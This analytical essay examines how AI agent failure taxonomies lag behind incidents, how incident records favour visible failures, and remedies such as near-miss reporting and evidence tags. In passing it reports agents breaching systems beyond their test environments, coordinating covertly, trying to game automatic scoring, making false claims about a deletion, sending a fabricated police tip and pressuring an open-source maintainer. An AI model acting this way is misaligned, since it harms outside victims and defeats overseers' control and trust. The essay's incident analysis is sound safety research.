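### Four cases compared

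The Medicare case has a different delay, between the breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia. OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, on 10 September. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives the same interval. The breach came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI notified Australia 15 days after publishing its report on that attack.

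In the table, a range means that only the month is certain for one event. "Documented" means the maintainers themselves named the case or product.

| Starting point | Later event | Interval | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days | Same case |
| | OpenAI attributes it to its agents, 20 July | 9 days | Same case |
| | OpenAI and METR publish their reports, 26 August | 46 days | Same case |
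| | Cisco's version 2, September | 52–81 days | Documented |
| | "Control incident" category, 16 October | 97 days | Sequence only |
| Medicare breach, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI notifies Australia, 10 September | 84 days | Same case |
| | "Control incident" category, 16 October | 120 days | Sequence only |
| Replit deletion, about 18 July 2025 | Cisco's version 1, about December 2025 | About 5 months | No dedicated category |
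| | Cisco's version 2, September 2026 | 410–439 days | Documented |
| OpenClaw's launch, January 2026 | ATBench-Claw, April | 60–119 days | Documented |
| | Microsoft's revision, 4 June | 124–154 days | Documented |

Most of the delay came at different stages in the two cases. In the Medicare case, 84 of the 120 days passed before the victim heard from OpenAI, so revising the taxonomy faster would have helped little. Lemkin posted about the Replit deletion almost immediately, and nearly all of the delay came after that.

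Cisco's publishing schedule explains only part of that delay. The company published the first version of its taxonomy about five months after the deletion and could have included a category for it. But it organized the taxonomy around attackers' objectives, which left no obvious place for a failure without an attacker. More frequent updates to the same structure might not have fixed this.

The lag also depends on the taxonomy. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy included a scenario much like the Replit deletion before it happened, so its revision lag for that failure is negative, as it should be when a top-down category works.

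The intervals for OpenClaw start at its launch because no single failure led to the revisions. Microsoft cited security problems that others found soon after the launch. Yang and colleagues worked largely from OpenClaw's documentation, so their interval of two to four months shows how quickly researchers can adapt a taxonomy to a new product but gives little evidence of how quickly anyone learns from a failure.

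### Late notification

The Medicare delay was not unusual. TechRadar's columnist reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Late notice can also leave maintainers without the evidence they need. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days. With that policy, a victim notified 84 days after a breach has six days to save the records from that day, and one notified after four months has already lost them. Maintainers might then know that a failure occurred but be unable to tell whether it needs a new category.

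Disclosure can be much faster when testers expect problems and intend to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July and reported them less than five weeks later, on 4 August, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

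A legal deadline might shorten some of these delays. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours start when a company discovers the incident, the rule would not shorten the delay in a case like the Philadelphia tip, which went unnoticed for ten weeks.

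### Delay in incident databases

No published study seems to measure how long agent failures take to reach AI incident databases. Researchers could estimate this delay by comparing the date of each failure with the date a database added it, but they would have to allow for failures that nobody has reported yet.

Suppose half of all failures enter a database after one month and the other half after a year, so the average delay is 6.5 months. Someone who studies only the past six months of failures will find none of the slow half and conclude that the average delay is one month. In the same way, a study of agent failures in August 2026 would have missed Gemini's May breaches, because Google had not yet confirmed them.

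Restricting the study to failures at least two years old would reduce the error, but few agents were in use that long ago. Epidemiologists have statistical methods for handling late reports of recent infections, and these may work better for agent failures. The methods still need an estimate of the longest delays, and they would miss failures that nobody ever reports.

### Release cycles

Even a failure that becomes public immediately may not be added to a taxonomy until its next version. If maintainers publish every *T* days and failures are equally likely on any day, the average wait is *T*/2 days. If the maintainers stop accepting changes *c* days before publication, the average wait is *T*/2 + *c* days.

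Microsoft published the two versions of its taxonomy 406 days apart, on 24 April 2025 and 4 June 2026. If it kept to that interval, a new failure would wait an average of 203 days for the next version, or 263 days if each version excluded failures from the 60 days before publication. One interval isn't enough to establish a schedule, and Microsoft calls its taxonomy a "living document". But if the next version also takes 406 days, it will appear on 15 July 2027, just over a year after the Hugging Face attack. That delay could matter because none of Microsoft's current categories obviously covers agents that coordinate without an attacker.

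OWASP has published three editions of its list for LLM applications since 2023, about one every year and a half. It also publishes a quarterly round-up of incidents. According to SC Media, the round-up for the third quarter of 2026 includes the Hugging Face attack and a malicious software package that an Anthropic agent published during an evaluation. Developers can write scenarios from these cases long before the next edition of the list. Publishing both works well because the list can stay stable while the round-up changes each quarter.

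MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, had several numbered releases in 2025. Frequent releases suit a large catalogue, where adding an entry doesn't mean removing another. But ATLAS focuses on attacks, so a failure without an attacker could stay out of the catalogue however often MITRE updates it.

Government guidance can be far slower. NIST revised its main guide to incident response in 2012 and not again until 2025, according to Nelson (2026) in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. NIST now plans to update the guide for AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The agencies avoided waiting for that update by publishing the "control incident" definition in a short voluntary document.

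### The costs of speed

The Hugging Face case shows what maintainers can miss by writing a category too soon. In July, the public knew that an internal OpenAI model had helped compromise another company's systems. A maintainer could reasonably have written a category called "model escapes its test environment". The August reports showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the activity aimed at Hugging Face. Shivam adds that many agents thought their tasks were impossible and began by looking for ways around the test's automatic scoring.

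These findings change which tests a developer should write. A sandbox test would still be useful, but it wouldn't show whether agents coordinate through an unintended channel or whether an impossible task makes them more likely to cheat. The understanding of Replit's case changed even faster. For about a day, the deletion appeared irreversible because the agent had said it was.

One well-documented case should be enough to create a category when the harm could be severe. Maintainers could wait for a second case as a safeguard, but this works worst for rare disasters. It adds about six months for a type of failure that becomes public twice a year on average, and about ten years for one that does so once in ten years.

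Frequent revisions also make it harder to compare counts over time. Suppose each conversion to a new version mislabels 2% of the old records and the errors never cancel out. After three years, about 6% of the oldest labels would be wrong with annual revisions, and about 22% with quarterly revisions. Maintainers can keep these errors from accumulating by saving the original evidence and relabeling it directly, but that takes more work.

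Retraining agents on a hastily defined category can do more damage than mislabeling a failure. After reading about the message board, a developer might train agents never to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's report says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and it describes persistence as valuable, though persistence can amplify misaligned behavior. An agent trained to avoid communication or persistence might fail at ordinary teamwork or give up on difficult tasks. Task performance fell in one of the Shanghai laboratory's tests of safety training, which is a reason for caution.

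Definitions written quickly can also be hard to withdraw. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the agencies' new terms to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Once an insurance policy refers to a "control incident", changing the definition could change who pays for a loss. The agencies labeled the document version 1.0 and left severity scores for future work, but a company may copy the definition into a contract without these signs that it is unfinished.

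### Provisional categories

Maintainers could publish a provisional category as soon as someone confirms that the failure happened. The category would need a permanent code, a description of what the agent did, a list of what investigators don't yet know and a review date. At the review, maintainers could confirm the category, change it or retire it without reusing its code.

Developers could use the category in tests immediately but keep it out of training data until the review. A bad test wastes some time but is easy to delete, whereas training on a bad category may make a model behave worse on tasks unrelated to the original failure, and its developers may not notice until after release.

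For the Hugging Face attack, maintainers could have opened a category on 21 July for "uninstructed action outside the test environment". Developers would have had five weeks to test their sandboxes before the full reports appeared. With those reports, the maintainers could then have added a subcategory for unauthorized coordination between agents and filed the attempts to manipulate the scorer under reward hacking.

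Provisional categories can pile up unchecked if maintainers postpone reviews, so a missed review should remove the category from the default set of tests. Organizations may also give the same event different names. The column in Eurasia Review warns that one company may report a "safety anomaly" where another reports a cyber incident, and proposes a short common record of the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how people detected and contained it, and who was affected. Organizations could agree on those fields well before they agree on a name for the failure.

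## Whether categories drawn from the record favour visible failures

Revising a taxonomy more often helps only with failures that somebody notices and writes down. If those failures differ systematically from the rest, a taxonomy built from them will favour failures that are easy to see.

### A simple model

The expected number of records for a kind of failure is the number of times it occurs multiplied by its visibility, which is the probability that people notice, report and record a given case. In this invented example, two kinds of failure are equally common:

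| | Agent deletes a database | Agent gives outdated advice that the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 |
| Visibility | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected records | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one record | Over 99.9% | About 5% |

The last row is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*, where *v* is the visibility and *n* the number of failures. Maintainers who wait for a case before adding a category would almost certainly add one for the deletions but probably not for the outdated advice. Waiting longer would help only slowly, since after 1,000 cases of outdated advice there would still be a 37% chance that nobody had recorded one.

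A visibility of 0.1% is quite plausible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a failure and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its scope. A failure with a 76% chance of passing each stage has a visibility of about 19%, while one with a 32% chance has a visibility of about 0.1%. A moderate disadvantage at every stage compounds to a 180-fold difference.

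Sudden, dramatic events with vocal English-speaking victims enter the record most easily, while slow and diffuse harms seldom do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

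They also estimated that in 2024 about 2.4 million conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for that year, both suicides. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because it relies on OpenAI's tests of especially difficult conversations and applies the results to every chatbot. A conversation is also a much smaller unit than the deaths that databases usually record. But even if the true number were a hundred times lower, the database would have only one record for every 12,000 such conversations.

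Visibility can also change from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, while matches in the database rose from 2 to 12. Three of the 12 were safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem, leaving six individual cases. The estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, but someone who looked only at the database would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

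The same selection affects failures by agents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for signs of AI systems scheming. It acknowledges that this method favors behavior dramatic enough to post about and users with enough technical knowledge to recognize it. Developers at companies often can't share what they see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report.

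According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), companies may fix a security flaw quietly, or the attacker may escape notice, whereas people who spread misinformation want attention. Security failures may therefore be recorded less often, which is another possible reason, besides OWASP's "defense effect", why misinformation ranked so much higher than prompt injection in OWASP's incident counts.

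Even the "failure goes undetected" mode of Wang and colleagues contains only failures that somebody eventually detected.

### Why statistics can't fill the gap

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next record will need a new category by dividing the number of categories that appear exactly once by the total number of records. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a collection has 200 records and four categories with a single record each, the chance is about 2%.

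This estimate can help maintainers decide whether to keep reading the same database, but it applies to the next record, not the next failure. In the example above, a typical collection would hold ten deletions and no cases of outdated advice. No category appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next record belongs to a new category is zero. That is nearly right, because the next record has only a 0.5% chance of being about outdated advice, even though half of all failures are of that kind. Collecting more records would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe records rather than failures. Wang and colleagues' saturation check has the same limitation.

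Comparing two collections doesn't solve the problem either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Wang and colleagues' two databases contain 20 and 16 incidents with "agent" in the title, and 6 of these appear in both. The method would give an estimated total of about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 / 6), compared with the 30 that appear in at least one database.

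However, the method assumes that appearing in one sample doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Both databases depend heavily on the press, so they tend to include the same famous incidents and miss those no journalist covered. The true total could be far higher than 53. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that duplicate reports in the Agent Incident Registry can't show how many events nobody disclosed, because its sources overlap and are not a random sample.

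### How disclosure shapes the Agent Incident Registry

The registry records how each event became public, which makes this selection easier to see. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records when they froze the collection on 5 September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation that supported it, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked one. A second person checked every record and its labels. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

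| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw typically reports it to the company before publishing it. Such reports seldom involve a victim. The overall figure of 38% therefore reflects the mix of routes more than the danger of agents. Publishing another 487 harmless flaws would lower it to 19% without making any agent safer.

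A few publishers can also greatly change the share of records that involve realized harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. One security-research blog, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336, none with realized harm. Without it, the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 67 of 166, or 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these figures as a test of how much the result depends on its sources, and the 40% is no closer to a true rate than the 24%.

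Among the same 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but most of this apparent effect of autonomy disappears after adjusting for the mix of routes. Disclosures and demonstrations supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this mix, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems, though some of the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

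Unreported events could change the result even more. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using Manski's method to calculate how far they could move a result under the most extreme assumptions. Suppose the 336 records were a tenth of all such events. The true share of events that caused harm could then be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the missing events caused harm, to about 92%, if all of them did.

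Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, rank companies or set benchmark priorities. A company with a good disclosure program will have more records than one that stays silent. People rarely report a safeguard that worked. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, as does a single deleted database.

Like a red-team finding, a record can justify adding a leaf but not how many scenarios the leaf gets. Maintainers also should not retire a leaf just because the registry has no records of it.

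### A gap that the record exposed

Test designers have blind spots too, and the record sometimes reveals them. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to produce its prompt-injection tests, so every case involves an attacker.

Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to the kinds of product in their registry. They assigned 434 cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None of the cases fell under the other nine attack surfaces, which include memory stores, plugins and multi-agent systems. Even this matching overstates InjecAgent's coverage, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic framework.

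InjecAgent's omission of accidents is the more important gap. The registry's 92 safety failures without an attacker include destructive shell commands and agents that published material without being told to. Not all 92 are relevant to a test of language-model agents, though. The published breakdowns imply that 44 of them involved physical machines that don't use generative AI, and that in another ten the agent did not itself act. That leaves 38 cases in which a generative agent caused the failure on its own, 34 of them with realized harm, and InjecAgent covers none of the 38.

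To close this gap, testers would have to vary the agent's workload, permissions, starting conditions and means of recovery, without any hostile text, rather than add more attacks. For example, they could give an agent a nearly full disk or an outdated backup and see what it does. Experts can think of these scenarios without a record, as Microsoft did when it described an agent that deletes a database's records to free up space. But designers who are mainly interested in attacks are less likely to overlook such scenarios if they have a record of real accidents.

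The registry mostly contains accidents that someone had a reason to look for, and test suites have the same weakness with rare attacks. Security researchers get credit for finding attacks, so they publish even those that hurt nobody, but hardly anyone gets credit for publishing an agent's harmless mistake. There was no realized harm in 280 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations, compared with only 5 of the 92 accidents. So although the record revealed that the tests lacked accidents, it leaves out most of the near misses that could show what other accidents to expect.

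### Whether the bias feeds on itself

The bias toward visible failures could grow over time if developers set scenario quotas by incident counts. A visible failure would get more scenarios, and testers and monitoring software would become better at detecting it. They would then record it more often, which would lead to still more scenarios.

Whether this happens depends on what the testing changes. Suppose failures A and B each occur 50 times a year, with a visibility of 20% for A and 2% for B. The first year's records would be 10 and 1, so A would get 91% of the scenarios. The table shows three possible results a year later, assuming that B gets too little attention to change:

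| Effect of a year's testing on A | A's failures | A's visibility | A's records | B's records | A's next share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Monitors recognize A more often | 50 | 40% | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Developers fix most of A's causes | 10 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The bias persists in the first case, grows in the second and shrinks in the third. A category with no records is worse off than B because it gets no scenarios. Testers are therefore unlikely to find a case, and the category's count stays at zero until somebody outside the process reports one.

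Some evidence supports individual steps in this loop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans partly reflects how much it invests in detection. Looking harder for a problem can therefore increase the number of cases found, although account bans are very different from agent tests.

Kumar and colleagues report that the registry already supplies starting points for automatically generated red-team scenarios. But they also use it to find mechanisms missing from the generated tests, and they advise against using record counts to set priorities. If developers follow that advice, they can use the record without strengthening its bias.

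*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes how journalists may stop covering individual incidents as AI systems become routine. A familiar failure could then appear less often in the AI Incident Database even though it continues to happen. That would weaken the loop, but it could also lead maintainers to retire a category that developers still need.

To measure the whole loop, researchers would need several years of quotas, test results and incident counts from the same developer. They would also need an independent measure of how often each failure occurs, because a rising count could mean that the failure had become more common.

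### Minimum quotas

Developers can give every category a minimum number of scenarios instead of allocating scenarios by the number of recorded cases. With 1,000 scenarios and 20 categories, for example, they could reserve 20 scenarios for each category and divide the remaining 600 according to severity or expected use. Five categories with no recorded cases would then get at least 100 scenarios in total, whereas quotas based on counts would give them none.

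The right minimum number of scenarios per category depends on how rare a failure the developers want to catch. If an agent fails in 5% of a category's scenarios, 20 scenarios have a 64% chance of revealing at least one failure. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 scenarios per category, or 1,180 across 20 categories, which is more than the whole budget. So developers may have to set high minimums only for the categories whose failures could do the most damage.

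A quota also doesn't ensure good scenarios, and quality is hardest to judge when nobody has seen the failure happen. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety scenarios for agents, had two annotators rate ten scenarios from each of 16 risk subcategories for realism, correct labeling and suitable tools. Their pass-or-fail judgments agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios. The most common problems were unclear roles or tasks and scenarios that didn't match their label.

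Mislabeled scenarios matter most when a category has no real cases. Twenty scenarios labeled "collusion between agents" could meet the quota even if they all showed ordinary misunderstandings. Reviewers are more likely to notice this if they check ten scenarios per category than if they check a random sample, which might include only one or two from that category.

### Near-miss reporting

Aviation collects reports of failures that harmed nobody. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between a pilot and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, which had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

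The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting program in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the program had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union argued that the FAA could not be the one to receive reports and proposed NASA instead. In April 1976 the two agencies started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA funds.

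NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what people get in return for a report. NASA removes everything that could identify them and destroys the original report. The FAA waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and more than 8,800 a month by 2023.

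Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, and if they find a hazard they can alert whoever has the authority to fix it. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake closed pavement for part of the taxiway. Analysts also select some reports for full coding with the system's taxonomy.

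A similar system could make a large difference for agent failures that people notice but do not report. Suppose a failure occurs 50 times with a visibility of 0.1%, and there are ten near misses for each occurrence. If people reported 1% of the near misses, the expected number of reports would be five, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99%, compared with about 5% without near-miss reports.

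Near-miss reporting helps people disclose failures they have noticed, but it would do little for failures that go undetected. A flight crew that nearly hits a mountain usually finds out, whereas a user who accepts outdated advice may never learn that it was wrong.

Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't establish the total frequency of a failure or a stable trend. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because there were far fewer flights during the pandemic. Maintainers of a taxonomy could use such reports to find new categories but would need other evidence to set quotas.

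For AI, the hardest part may be persuading companies and their staff to participate. An engineer who reports an agent's near miss could expose the employer to lawsuits or bad publicity. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends reporting channels that take little effort to use, protection for people who raise problems, and a set procedure for turning their observations into new tests. The FAA's failed program suggests that whoever receives the reports should also be independent of anyone who can punish the reporter.

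Governments have shown some interest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for assessing reporting systems. In October, US agencies published "control incident" guidance that also defines near misses, but it is voluntary. The mandatory rules are narrower: Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law would require an ordinary company to report that its agent almost deleted its customer records.

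Companies could record some near misses automatically by logging each dangerous action that a safeguard blocks and the number of tasks the agent attempted. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* argues that such logs would supply the denominators that public databases lack. A company would then know, for instance, that its agent tried to delete production data in 3 of 10,000 tasks. Outsiders would still need the company to share the figures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but that others can't analyze incidents kept in internal databases.

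### Evidence tags

A taxonomy can also include the kind of evidence behind each category, so that readers don't mistake a forecast for a common problem or a missing record for safety. The attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS has done this since September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
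- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

With such tags, maintainers can keep a category that nobody has seen in the wild without overstating the evidence for it. The tags would need changes to suit agent failures in general. The definition of "realized" requires an attacker, so it excludes the Replit deletion. The tags also lack a level for failures that experts expect but nobody has produced, such as some catastrophic ones.

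Tags don't reveal hidden failures, and people can use them in ways that restore the bias toward visible ones. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users prioritize emerging or mature threats. Someone who tests only "realized" techniques will test those whose victims noticed and reported the attacks, and could miss a technique that attackers use undetected, because it could remain tagged "demonstrated" for years.

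A second tag for how likely anyone is to notice the failure would help. An empty category is mildly reassuring for agents that delete databases, because the owners would usually complain, but it means very little for agents that gradually weaken their users' judgment. Mengesha and colleagues follow a similar principle when they estimate trends. They give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, so that missing data isn't mistaken for an absence of harm.

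### Testing outside the taxonomy

Quotas and tags help only with failures that somebody has already named. To find others, testers have to explore without a list of categories and name what they find afterwards.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how categories can be built from the bottom up without a real accident, using simulated robots. AI agents generated unusual layouts for a robot to cross, and the simulator recorded collisions, long detours and timeouts. The researchers then grouped the layouts that caused trouble. One group had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which revealed a weakness in how the robot navigated. In the terms of ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, this moved the scenarios from "unknown unsafe" to "known unsafe".

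Software agents are harder to test this way. A simulator can count collisions automatically, but deciding whether an agent should have sent an email may take a person who knows the business. The search also covers only what the simulator can vary. A generator that changes the positions of obstacles won't expose a problem with the robot's battery, and a test environment with one agent won't reveal collusion. Developers therefore need to vary their test environments as well as their scenarios, and to include some testers who haven't studied the taxonomy.

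Exploration doesn't show which of the new failures would have gone unrecorded in ordinary use, but developers could measure visibility directly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends introducing controlled faults into realistic workflows to see whether the organization detects, contains and recovers from them. If a company planted 200 harmless errors in its agents' work and staff reported 40, it could estimate a visibility of 20% for errors of that kind in that company.

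If staff reported none of the 200, the true reporting rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, an empty incident log would be almost worthless as evidence about that category. The company could then work on better detection, or on scenarios that don't depend on anyone having noticed the failure before.
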